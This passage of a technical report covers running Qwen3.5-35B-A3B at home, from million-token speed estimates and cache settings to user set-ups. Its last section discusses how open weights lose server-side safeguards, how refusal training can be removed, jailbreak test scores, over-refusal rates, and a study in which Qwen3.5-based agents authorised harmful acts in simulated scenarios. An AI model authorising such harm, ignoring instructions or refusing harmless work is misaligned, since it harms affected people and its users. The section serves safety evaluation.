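| 8K | 852 | 53 | 9.6 s | 813 | 47 | 10 s |
| 16K | 2,238 | 37 | 7.3 s | 768 | 41 | 21 s |
| 32K | 2,098 | 35 | 16 s | 704 | 32 | 47 s |
| 64K | 1,739 | 35 | 38 s | 559 | 21 | 117 s |
| 128K | 1,123 | 33 | 117 s | – | – | – |
| 195K | 793 | 31 | 252 s | – | – | – |

In the four-bit run, the machine read 16K tokens in less time than 8K, which is impossible if it processed all the text in the same way. The program, oMLX, probably skipped part of the input. The four-bit run used a version released after oMLX added SpecPrefill, an experimental feature that does this. The five-bit run used a version from before the feature was added, and its speed falls smoothly as the input grows.

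*Speculative Prefill* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduced a technique for speeding up prefill, and *feat: SpecPrefill* (Thump604, 2026) adapted it for Macs. In the Mac version, a small draft model first reads the whole text and scores each token by how much attention it receives. The large model then reads only the highest-scoring stretches of 32 tokens, which keep their original positions. Keeping 20 per cent of the text made prefill 1.8 times as fast for the 35B model. For the 122B model, the speedup rose from 3.7 times at 8K tokens to 5.4 times at 128K.

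The large model never processes the skipped text, so it can't use details the small model missed. Skipping also leaves a shorter cache to read during decoding, which would explain why the four-bit run generated 35 tokens per second at 64K and the five-bit run only 21. The 252-second result is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the M1 Ultra can process a whole archive.

Two other Macs reached 200,000 tokens without any sudden jump in speed. According to oMLX, an M5 Max took 226 seconds to start writing and then wrote 25 tokens per second, while an M4 Pro took more than 15 minutes and then wrote nine.

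### An estimate for a million tokens

None of these runs comes close to a million tokens, but the multiplication count suggests a way to extrapolate. If total work has one part proportional to length and another proportional to its square, the average time per token should follow a straight line:

time per token = a + b × length

For the four-bit M1 Ultra run, the calculation has four steps:

1. At 131,072 tokens, the machine took 0.890 milliseconds per token. At 200,000, it took 1.262.
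2. The slope b is therefore (1.262 − 0.890) / 68,928, or 0.00000539 milliseconds for each token of length, which leaves 0.185 milliseconds for a.
3. At 65,536 tokens, the line gives 0.538 milliseconds. The measured time was 0.575, about seven per cent more.
4. At a million tokens, the line gives 5.57 milliseconds per token, or 5,570 seconds in total.

The first word of the answer would take about an hour and a half to appear. This estimate is extrapolated from a run one-fifth as long and assumes that the software keeps skipping text in the same way. Applying the same method to the five-bit run's readings at 32K and 64K gives about 3.4 hours. That is the better estimate for an M1 Ultra that processes all the text, though it relies on a longer extrapolation. A 64 GB machine might run out of memory first.

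The next table applies the method to other machines. For the two graphics cards, the lower figure is correct if Hardware Corner's speeds were measured at a given depth, and the higher figure is correct if they are averages. The M5 Max has a range because it slowed down more between 128K and 195K than between 64K and 128K.

| Machine | Readings used | Estimated wait for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
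| RTX 5090 | 131K and 262K | 14–26 minutes |
| RTX 3090 | 65K and 131K | 32–58 minutes |
| M5 Max | 64K, 128K and 195K | 1.2–1.7 hours |
| M1 Ultra, probably skipping text | 128K and 195K | 1.5 hours |
| M3 Ultra, 60 cores | 32K and 64K | 1.6 hours |
| M1 Ultra, reading everything | 32K and 64K | 3.4 hours |
| M4 Pro | 128K and 195K | 5.4 hours |

A faster card shortens the wait considerably, but at these lengths doubling the input still makes the wait nearly four times as long. The figures for the graphics cards also depend on the model and its cache fitting as they did in the shorter tests. A million tokens would require compressing the cache on the RTX 5090 and moving some experts to ordinary memory on the RTX 3090, and either change could slow the machine down.

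The multiplication count also gives a minimum time. With one addition per multiplication, a million tokens require about 88,000 trillion operations. According to figures from EXO, which develops software for running models across several computers, the M3 Ultra can perform 26 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, can perform 100 trillion (relayed in Willison, 2025). At full speed, the M3 Ultra would need 56 minutes and the Spark 15.

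However, the Spark can read only 273 GB of memory per second, compared with the Mac's 819, so it is worse suited to decoding. EXO connected the two so that the Spark processed the input and sent the KV cache to the Mac, which generated the answer. Sending a million-token cache at 16 bits over EXO's 10-gigabit connection would take only about 17 seconds.

### Writing after a million tokens

On an RTX 5090, decoding should remain usable with a million-token context. In Hardware Corner's test, the time per token rose from 6.1 milliseconds at 4K to 10.3 milliseconds at 262K. If that trend continued, it would reach about 22 milliseconds at a million (45 tokens per second), and nearly three quarters of that time would be spent on the cache.

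Dürrmeier and Lerner found that attention takes up even more of the time in other models. They timed one block of each model during decoding, on three generations of Nvidia workstation cards, with up to a million tokens. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, attention took nearly all the time at a million tokens. In GPT-OSS, it already took half the time at 8K tokens. They didn't test Qwen3.5, whose attention time should grow more slowly because only a quarter of its layers keep a growing cache.

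In the same study, the latest card had almost twice the memory speed of its predecessor but ran attention only about 12 per cent faster at long lengths for the two smaller Qwen3 models. With a single user and few attention heads, the software didn't create enough parallel work to keep the card busy. Splitting the cache into sections and processing them in parallel can help. llama.cpp seems to do much better than the software in the study. Its slowdown on the RTX 5090 implies that llama.cpp reads a 16-bit cache at about 1,250 GB per second, roughly 70 per cent of the card's rated memory speed.

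However, a 16-bit cache for a million tokens doesn't fit on that card. A compressed cache isn't necessarily faster, because the software has less data to read but must unpack it for each token. In a test of the dense 27B model at 128K tokens, oMLX reported that a three-bit TurboQuant cache slowed decoding from 19.4 to 7.3 tokens per second and prefill only from 238 to 226.

Macs may also slow down far more than the RTX 5090. In the five-bit M1 Ultra run, decoding fell from 32 tokens per second at 32K to 21 at 64K. If the time per token kept rising at that rate, decoding would fall below two tokens per second at a million tokens of context.

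### Storing the processed input

A user with several questions about the same documents doesn't have to repeat the long wait, because the software can save the KV cache and DeltaNet tables after the first reading and load them for the next question. Thump604 did this for a fixed set of instructions about 10,000 tokens long, which cut about 57 seconds from each request with the 122B model. oMLX can keep the saved data on a solid-state disk.

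Reuse works only up to the first token that differs, because everything after it depends on what came before. The documents should therefore come first and the question last. In Qwen's hybrid design, the software can cut a KV cache at any token, but it can't roll back a DeltaNet table the same way, because each new token overwrites part of it. For layers like these, oMLX saves snapshots at intervals and resumes from the latest one that still matches the text.

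This cache slows prefill slightly. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, oMLX measured a prefill speed of 2,384 tokens per second at 16K with the cache on and 2,470 with it off.

The saving is especially large for agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and send the model the whole history each time. A user on Nvidia's developer forum described an agent whose input started at 10,000 tokens and grew by about 5,000 per prompt to 150,000 or more. Over the 29 requests needed to reach 150,000, the model would process about 2.3 million tokens without reuse and 150,000 with it.

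New text still takes longer to process when the stored context is long. By the estimates above, adding 5,000 tokens to a stored context of one million tokens would take 8 to 15 seconds on the RTX 5090 and about two minutes on the M1 Ultra.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Qwen3.5 includes a small extra module for multi-token prediction, which can speed up decoding but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. As OptIQ's *Getting MTP to actually work on Apple Silicon* explains, the module proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the tokens before the first one the main model rejects. In a dense model, checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the hardware reads the same weights either way.

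Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding than dense models do. Hugging Face's *Accelerating Qwen3.6 on Intel® Core™ Ultra Series 3 with DFlash* notes that each drafted token may need different experts, and reading them all can cancel much of the saving.

The reported gains for the 35B model are correspondingly small. Thump604 measured 65.3 tokens per second for text with multi-token prediction and 63.8 for image requests without it, though the two tasks aren't strictly comparable. Techyon's *RTX 5080 16GB* summarises a user test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 128K in which drafting gave no benefit, but part of the model was in ordinary memory. In principle, drafting should help more at a million tokens, since one pass over the large cache could serve several tokens.

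### Models with cheaper attention

A different model design can shorten the first wait much more than these methods. *MiniCPM-SALA* uses sparse attention in a quarter of its layers, which compares each token with only the most relevant parts of the earlier text. The other layers have a fixed-size memory, much like Qwen's. On an Nvidia A6000D, a 96 GB workstation card, the model processed 256K tokens in 52 seconds and a million in 250 seconds, or 4.9 times as long for four times the text. The multiplication count for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grows about 13 times over the same range.

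The MiniCPM model processed a million tokens in just over four minutes on an A6000D, even though it uses all 9 billion of its parameters for every token, three times as many as Qwen's model uses. The A6000D isn't a consumer card, but the team also ran a million tokens on an RTX 5090, which is.

Later Qwen models may have similar savings. oMLX lists prefill speeds for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next of 1,112 tokens per second at 4K and 1,100 at 64K, a drop of one per cent. Over the same range, the prefill speed of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the RTX 5090 fell by about 30 per cent.

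## What people ran at home and with which tools

Home users have tried the model on far more kinds of hardware than the systematic speed tests cover, from a thin laptop to the most expensive gaming cards. Many published the exact settings that worked, which is good evidence that the model runs on those machines. Their results may not be typical, because people whose attempts fail are less likely to write them up. Few of these users systematically checked the quality of the answers.

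### From Alibaba's files to a running model

Alibaba publishes the weights in the format used by Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. Its Qwen team lists several programs that can read these files directly, including vLLM and SGLang, which mostly run on servers. The original files are about 70 GB, too large for most home machines, so users usually download a compressed copy made by someone else.

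Most of these copies are GGUF files, made by volunteers such as AesSedai and small firms such as Unsloth. A GGUF file contains the weights, the list of tokens and the chat template, which arranges messages in the form the model saw in training. The part of the model that processes images comes in a separate file. Mac owners can also use copies made for MLX, Apple's software library for running models on its own chips. One example is *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-3bit*, a three-bit version by faelfernandes with instructions in Portuguese.

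The user then starts a server, a program that loads the file and handles requests from other programs. Most local servers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so a coding tool written for a hosted model needs little more than a new address and model name. AesSedai's download page gives instructions for using the file with about ten programs, including chat applications and agents. The text stays on the user's machine unless one of those programs sends it elsewhere, for example in a web search.

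### How the tools relate

llama.cpp does the actual computing in many home set-ups. It runs GGUF files on graphics cards from several makers, on Apple chips or on an ordinary processor, and it can split one model between a graphics card and RAM. Its server, llama-server, gives the user control over almost every setting through command-line options.

Ollama and LM Studio are easier to use than llama.cpp and rely largely on its code to run GGUF models. Ollama downloads and starts a model with one command and automatically chooses settings such as the context length. LM Studio is a desktop application with a model search and a chat window. SGNL Intelligence's *Your GPU Can Code Now*, a machine-assisted summary of user reports from March 2026, puts llama.cpp at about 2.5 times the speed of LM Studio and 1.5 times that of Ollama on the same hardware, but doesn't describe the tests. Different default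 settings could explain much of the gap, since the programs share so much code.

MLX is a library, so users need a program built on it, such as oMLX. Because a Mac's processor and graphics unit share memory, MLX doesn't have to copy data between them.

vLLM is a server program designed to handle many requests at once, which makes it more useful to a company than to one person at home. The project's own instructions, vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, list a single 24 GB card as enough for a four-bit copy but give no context length for it. The window would probably be short, since Joshua8 AI could fit only about 92,000 tokens on a 32 GB card with vLLM. The instructions also describe the reuse of already processed text as experimental for this model, a drawback for agents.

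### A worked set-up on a 16 GB card

NJannasch.Dev's *I Tried to Run Qwen at 160K Context on a 16GB GPU* gives a complete recipe for the February model on an Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti. The author connected the card to a mini PC that had no graphical desktop, which saved about 1 GB of graphics memory. The set-up took four steps:

1. Compile llama.cpp with support for Nvidia cards.
2. Download Unsloth's three-bit IQ3_XXS file, since a four-bit file is larger than the card's memory.
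3. Start llama-server with the chosen options.
4. Enter the server's address and the context limit in OpenCode, a coding agent.

The table shows the main options. The last column adjusts them for the advertised million tokens on an RTX 5090, based on the memory calculations for a four-bit cache and Qwen's recommended YaRN factor. Nobody appears to have published a run with those settings.

| Setting | Option in llama.cpp | RTX 5060 Ti, as used | RTX 5090, a million tokens |
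|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | `-m` | IQ3_XXS (three-bit) | Q4_K_XL (four-bit) |
| Context length | `-c` | 163840 | 1010000 |
| Cache format | `--cache-type-k`, `--cache-type-v` | q4_0 (four-bit) | q4_0 (four-bit) |
| Layers on the card | `-ngl` | 99 | 99 |
| Layers with experts in RAM | `--n-cpu-moe` | not used | not needed |
| YaRN | `--rope-scaling yarn`, `--yarn-orig-ctx`, `--rope-scale` | not used | 262144 and 4 |
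| Conversations at once | `-np` | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens per batch | `-b`, `-ub` | 512 and 256 | 512 and 256 |

A layer value of 99 means all layers, since the model has only 40. Small batches slow down reading a little but need less working memory.

On the RTX 5060 Ti, the weights took up 13,736 MiB, the cache 962 MiB and the working buffers 258 MiB. That left 348 MiB free, so little that a single oversized batch could crash the server. Of the 962 MiB of cache, the KV cache formula gives exactly 900 MiB for 163,840 tokens at four bits, and the DeltaNet tables add 60 MiB. The remaining 2 MiB is about what the layers' short filtering steps need.

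At first, NJannasch.Dev's server reread an 18,000-token set of instructions on every turn. NJannasch.Dev attributes this to sliding-window attention, a layer type that sees only recent tokens, but Qwen3.5 has no such layers. A more likely cause is the DeltaNet tables, which the server can't roll back without a saved snapshot. If so, the option that helped was probably `--ctx-checkpoints 64`, which saves such snapshots, rather than the sliding-window option that NJannasch.Dev credits.

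Processing the first long input took about 92 seconds, and the coding tool sometimes timed out before the server finished. Snapshots let the server resume where it had stopped. After that, a new message of about 1,000 tokens took just over a second to process, and the model generated 41 to 47 tokens per second. About one turn in ten still caused a delay of 4 to 35 seconds while the server reprocessed earlier text.

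Sessions lasting several hours filled the context window. The author turned on an option that drops the oldest tokens but keeps the initial instructions, which made sessions of more than four hours possible. The model can no longer refer to the dropped text, so extending a session this way does not give it a longer context.

The author ended up using the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for most work, because it left 3.7 GB of memory free with a window of about 250,000 tokens, and kept the 35B for harder reasoning. The post also lists the same reading time for both models, 64.8 seconds for 75,000 tokens. This is suspicious because the 9B uses three times as many parameters per token. The author may have copied one result into both columns, but the memory advantage doesn't depend on that figure.

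### Reports from other machines

*Qwen-3.5-16G-Vram-Local*, bungphe's copy of another user's project, also gives instructions for 16 GB cards. It uses a three-bit Q3_K_S file and was written for an RTX 5080 on Windows. The project's original author recommended a window of 120,000 tokens and reported about 120 tokens per second. Enlarging the window from 155,904 to 156,160 tokens cut the speed from 125 tokens per second to nine.

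The original author attributed this drop to the model's architecture and expected it on every card. NJannasch.Dev used a window of 163,840 tokens on a different card with the same amount of memory, so the limit isn't universal. The RTX 5080's memory may have been full, in which case Windows can move data to much slower system memory without an error message. Allowing four conversations at once also cut the speed to nine tokens per second, which fits this explanation because each conversation needs its own DeltaNet tables in memory. bungphe's version describes the original explanation as a hypothesis. It sets the window to 262,144 tokens but recommends 64,000 to 120,000 for everyday use.

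A third user tested the RTX 5060 Ti with a 100,000-token window. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* reports that the card processed a 99,961-token prompt at 1,154 tokens per second, which takes about 87 seconds, and generated 41 to 44 tokens per second. Most other reports give the window size but not the prompt length. The user chose a four-bit MXFP4 file, which is larger than the card's memory, so part of the model must have been in RAM.

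In April, the author of the 163,840-token set-up tried the successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same card. *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* reports these results with about 108,000 tokens loaded:

| Window | Cache | YaRN | Reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 4-bit | No | 1,261 | 46 |
| 262,144 | TurboQuant, 3-bit | No | 1,247 | 21 |
| 400,000 | TurboQuant, 3-bit | Yes | 1,239 | 21 |

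The larger window barely reduced speed, because the amount of text was the same, but the three-bit cache halved the writing speed. At 450,000 tokens the server started but ran out of memory on a large prompt, and at 500,000 even shorter tests failed. The author also tried a cache with five-bit keys and four-bit values, hoping for better accuracy. This made reading a 7,500-token prompt 14 times slower, probably because that version of llama.cpp had no fast method for the combination.

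Other users kept some of the experts in system RAM. In *RTX 5070 Ti + 9800X3D running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 79 t/s*, marlang reached 79 tokens per second with a 128K window on a 16 GB card. marlang warns that the common advice to move every expert off the card wastes much of the card's speed, because some experts still fit on it. marlang had Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, choose the settings, start the servers and run the tests.

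The model doesn't fit in 12 GB of graphics memory, even at three bits. In *Running Qwen 3.6 35B MoE on an RTX 3060 12GB via -ncmoe*, jeanfbrito got 22.9 tokens per second by keeping some experts in RAM. Without that option, the 13.2 GB file failed to load. The post cites another user who got up to 40.9 tokens per second on an RTX 3070 Ti with only 8 GB. Speed therefore doesn't depend on graphics memory alone, and the rest of the computer matters much more once experts move to RAM.

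One user of an M3 MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory reported 14 to 22 tokens per second for the 35B model and only two for the dense 27B, but gave no context length. *Qwen 3.5 Local*, by vamsi3, lists 70 to 90 tokens per second for a four-bit MLX copy of about 22 GB. A file that size would leave too little memory for the operating system on a 24 GB laptop, so the MacBook Air user must have run a smaller one.

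The longest context window in these accounts is 450,000 tokens, on an RTX 5090 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* gives the full command but no speed. Its only example of the model's output is a 3D scene with a video game character, written from a prompt of one or two sentences. The example shows that the server runs with a large window, but doesn't test how well the model uses a long text. The author warns that YaRN significantly weakens retrieval and reasoning past 262,144 tokens, and advises users to stay within that length for critical work.

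### Early faults and their fixes

Some of the first users had trouble with tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to have another program read a file or run a command. The chat template sets the format of these requests, and a mistake in it can make them unreadable. Unsloth corrected the template on 27 February, three days after the release. Anyone who had already downloaded the model, whoever made the file, needed a new copy or the corrected template. One user with an 8 GB RTX 3050 was happy with the model's coding but said that, with an older file, it sometimes got stuck in a loop while using tools.

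llama.cpp also needed repairs. According to SGNL Intelligence, the 35B model at first crashed the program because Qwen's position system stores four numbers per token, and llama.cpp had reserved space for only one. The developers fixed this within days. The same summary claims that llama.cpp's usual 16-bit cache format, fp16, quietly damages Qwen3.5's answers, and that users must switch to bf16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. It gives no measurements. Unsloth's guide to Qwen3.5 mentions bf16 only as something that might help if the model produces gibberish.

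Unsloth warned in its guide that no Qwen3.5 GGUF file worked in Ollama because the image part came in a separate file. Separately, a user in the discussion *Unable to use with ollama* followed the download page's instructions for the 9B model and got only an error message. Ollama's own copies of Qwen3.5 did load.

The other problem, which was easier to miss, was Ollama's small default context window. Ollama's *Context length* gives the default as 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. An RTX 5090 falls in the middle group, so it starts with about three per cent of the advertised million tokens. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 for agents and coding tools, and Stanford's computing guide warns that Ollama applies the 4,000-token limit whatever the model's native length. Users who didn't know this could easily blame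 the model for forgetting text it had never received. They can raise the limit with one setting if they have enough memory.

Users often complained that the model reasoned too much. In *Assist Qwen3.5:35B-A3B Tool Calling* (2026), a discussion among users of the home automation program Home Assistant, one person called the excessive reasoning "pathological". The same user found GLM-4.7-Flash better at calling tools but suspected that Ollama, not Qwen's model, was at fault. A user of the successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also had to stop the server in about half of all attempts because the model kept reasoning without reaching an answer.

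Long reasoning is more of a nuisance at home than on a fast hosted service. Unsloth's guide recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries, and a response that used them all would take about 12 minutes at 45 tokens per second.

Users can turn thinking off. InsiderLLM (2026), a newsletter on local models, reported that some did so for ordinary chat, while others instructed the model to think less. For general tasks, Unsloth recommends a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. For precise programming it recommends no penalty, presumably because code has to repeat the same names and symbols. A high penalty can also make answers slightly worse.

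### What people used it for

Coding is the most common use in these accounts. vamsi3 used the 35B model daily for programming, debugging and tool calls, and turned to the dense 27B model for the hardest problems. NJannasch.Dev used the 35B model for coding and documentation through OpenCode, an agent that reads project files, proposes changes and runs commands.

Willison (2026) quotes a similar account from Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp. Gerganov had used the successor Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks, on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip and on an RTX 5090. He described the tasks as "small mundane" ones and "nothing really impressive", but found the model helpful for maintaining software. This expert report is credible, but it concerns the dense 27B model, and Gerganov has an obvious interest in local models doing well.

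A less satisfied user said that when local Qwen3.5 models were given strict instructions not to do something, they followed them briefly, then did it anyway. The user thought coding required a context of at least 100,000 tokens without much loss of quality, and complained that most reports covered only very short contexts.

Others used the models as household assistants. Home Assistant users wanted one to operate devices through tool calls. *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* describes running the successor around the clock as an agent that carried out scheduled tasks and sent the results by Telegram or Signal. The agent ran inside a sandbox that restricted what it could do to the computer.

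Privacy is a major reason to run a model at home, but detailed accounts of work with private documents are much rarer than accounts of coding. The user with the 450,000-token set-up suggests using the extra length for exploratory searches and broad summaries, but doesn't describe doing either. None of these users reports loading a large private archive and checking the model's answers against it.

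Saving money is another motive, though the savings are hard to judge. NJannasch.Dev estimates that 2,000 requests a day use €6.60 of electricity a month and would cost €300 to €600 a month on a cloud service. The hardware cost at least €1,000. But with Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.5-Flash, the input for that many requests would cost only about $60 a month, assuming 10,000 tokens each. At that price, a local machine might take years to pay for itself.

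### How the lengths compare with a million tokens

The table compares the context windows in these accounts with the model's stated maximum of 1,010,000 tokens. A dash means the user gave no figure.

| Card | Model | Window | Share of the maximum | Longest single input reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3.5 | 100,000 | 10% | 99,961 |
| RTX 5080 | Qwen3.5 | about 120,000 | 12% | – |
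| RTX 5070 Ti | Qwen3.6 | 128K | 13% | – |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3.5 | 163,840 | 16% | about 90,000 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3.6 | 262,144 | 26% | about 108,000 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3.6 | 400,000 | 40% | about 108,000 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6 | 450,000 | 45% | – |

The longest single input was about a ninth of the maximum and came from a benchmark rather than everyday work. Most of the cards have 16 GB, half the memory in VentureBeat's claim, so their shorter windows don't contradict it. But owners of 32 GB cards had little to gain from a million-token window if they mainly wrote code, and they had good reasons to avoid it, including the long wait and the loss of accuracy.

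Some files come set for the longer window. *Ornith 1.0 35B 1M GGUF*, apparently a derivative of Qwen3.5, has YaRN settings for 1,048,576 tokens built in. Its maker checked that the model could find hidden facts, but measured the published speeds on an RTX 5090 with a window of only 16K. The page's Ollama example sets the window to 262,144 tokens, a quarter of the length in the file's name. Because YaRN is built into the file, it may also reduce accuracy on short texts.

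*Serving Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 1M Tokens on 2× DGX Spark* describes how one user ran the largest open Qwen3.5 model with vLLM, configured for a million tokens with a YaRN factor of 4. The two DGX Spark computers have 256 GB of memory in total, eight times as much as the graphics card in VentureBeat's claim.

A report that someone ran the 35B model with a million tokens on an 8 GB card remains unconfirmed, though the card may have barely enough memory. With every expert in RAM, the other 2.9 billion parameters would take up about 3.1 GB at eight bits, and a three-bit cache would need 4.5 GB, leaving about 1 GB for everything else. Reading a million tokens would probably take much longer than the 32 to 58 minutes estimated for an RTX 3090, which has three times the memory and could keep most of the experts on the card.

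## Which safeguards survive when anyone can run the weights

Running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at home requires no account with Alibaba, and the prompts never reach Alibaba's servers. That protects private documents, but it also removes most of the ways a company can detect and stop misuse of its model.

### Controls that depend on a server

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, these options are "lost permanently". The table applies this to the usual controls and adds two that developers build into the model itself.

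| Control | On a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The provider can log requests and look for patterns across accounts | Lost, unless the person running the model keeps a log |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks prompts and answers | Lost, unless the person running the model adds them |
| Account bans | The provider can shut a customer out | Lost, because there is no account |
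| Rate limits | The provider caps use per customer | Only the speed of the hardware limits use |
| Fixes | The provider updates the model for everyone at once | A fix reaches only people who download a new copy |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Lost, because existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Present | Present in the original file, but users can remove it |
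| Filtered training data | Dangerous knowledge is missing from the model | Still missing, and harder to put back |

Alibaba offers the same design as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3.5-Flash in *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* as a closed-weights model released a day after the downloadable one. If Alibaba learned that people were using the model to write malware, it could ban those customers from Flash, add a filter overnight or retire the service, but it could do nothing about copies of the 35B model that people had already downloaded.

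Like Unsloth's correction to the tool-call template, a safety fix would reach only people who replaced their files. Anyone who wanted the unsafe behaviour would have a reason not to install it.

Whoever runs the server can still impose controls. A company that runs the 35B model for its staff can log every request and add its own filters, and a firm that rents out access to it can ban customers. But these controls don't apply to anyone who runs the same weights on a private machine.

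The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Developers of hosted models therefore combine several safeguards, so that monitoring may catch what a filter misses. When someone runs the weights on their own machine, usually the only safeguard left is the model's own training.

### Safety tests of Qwen3.5 and other open models

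*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is the broadest published safety test of the 35B model. It covers 121 models with 46 tests in nine groups. The table gives the overall score and four of the nine group scores, all out of 100, where higher is better. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B is an open model of similar size.

| Test group | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemma4-26B-A4B | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
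|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 98.7 | 72.7 | 90.2 | 98.5 |
| Safety alignment | 85.5 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 78.4 | 82.3 | 87.9 | 82.3 |
| Privacy | 54.0 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 78.7 |
| Overall | 75.0 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The jailbreak tests include known manipulative prompts, requests in code or cipher, and prompts that a second model keeps rewriting. The Qwen model resisted nearly all of them. It did less well on safety alignment, which covers harmful requests and offensive content more generally, and it refused about a fifth of harmless requests.

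The two smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, score about 95 for safety alignment but only 55 to 63 for jailbreaks. All the models from 4 billion parameters up score higher for jailbreaks than for safety alignment, which is odd because it suggests they resist disguised harmful requests better than plain ones. Such an abrupt change looks more like a difference in settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering, than an effect of size. The two groups of tests also use different prompts and judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

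The tests behind the low privacy score check whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, such as email addresses, and whether it recognises requests for private information. The score doesn't mean that the model leaks a user's files, and a home user's documents stay on the machine regardless. It matters more to an organisation that lets the model answer questions about other people.

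Older results for a larger Qwen model are similar. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, collected scores from HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark of how well models refuse risky requests. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 0.79 out of 1, behind GPT-5 (0.93) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.90) but well ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 (0.48) and xAI's Grok 4 (0.40). It did worst on system and operational risks, a category that includes cybersecurity, scoring 0.61 against GPT-5's 0.98.

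Refusing a request in a chat is easier than behaving well as an agent. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested agents based on Qwen3.5 in ten simulated situations, including a drug launch, a contaminated product lot and a payroll deduction, in which the agent could authorise a harmful act. Over 2,460 runs, an agent designed to be "helpful" did so 17.5 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.8 per cent in a case about a former client's credentials to 67.1 per cent in the drug launch. Another model judged the results, so individual figures may be slightly off, but the differences between situations are far too large for small errors to matter much.

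Neither AISI nor its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears to have published a safeguards test of the 35B model. CAISI did compare answers from Qwen3-Next-80B and other models with Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages, but that evaluation concerns censorship, not misuse.

The most detailed government test of an open model's safeguards covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in both rounds. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits as an agent, over as many as 300 turns. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared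 with.

SaferAI, a non-profit, got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests with openly malicious wording, as CAISI's results suggest. A high refusal score on a list of blunt requests can therefore overstate how well a model's safeguards work in practice.

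How safe a model appears also depends on the scoring rules. Some models open with a warning and then give the harmful answer. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on starting safety training earlier, instructs its judge model to count such a response as an answer, not a refusal. A test that looked only for words of refusal would make the same model appear safer.

None of these tests covers an attacker who modifies the model itself, which anyone with the weights can do. Deniz and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies, like a customer of Qwen3.5-Flash. CAISI says that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. The 35B model's 98.7 is therefore good evidence about the unmodified version, but almost none about what a determined user could turn it into.

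### Safeguards built into the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. People publicly share versions of many open models with the refusals removed, and users publish benchmark scores for them. Refusal training still affects the large majority of people, who run the original model, but it doesn't stop those who most want to misuse the model.

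*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* shows how much a Qwen3.5 model's behaviour can change. Besides the "helpful" agent, the study tested "virtuous" and "subordinate" versions, whose labels suggest further training on mixes of 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The subordinate versions authorised the harmful act in 56.1 and 63.0 per cent of runs, more than three times the helpful agent's rate, while the virtuous versions did so in only 9.1 and 8.5 per cent. Whoever holds an open model's weights can therefore retrain it to be safer or more dangerous.

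Later training can also weaken safeguards by accident. Deniz and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Meta's model scored 96.6 for safety alignment, and DeepSeek's version scored 73.4. Part of that gap may exist because DeepSeek started from a copy without Meta's safety training. Still, someone who picks a retrained version for its reasoning may not realise that its refusals are weaker. The same could apply to the many unofficial versions of the Qwen models.

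When a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it. Anyone who wants to restore that knowledge has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than getting a model to share what it already knows.

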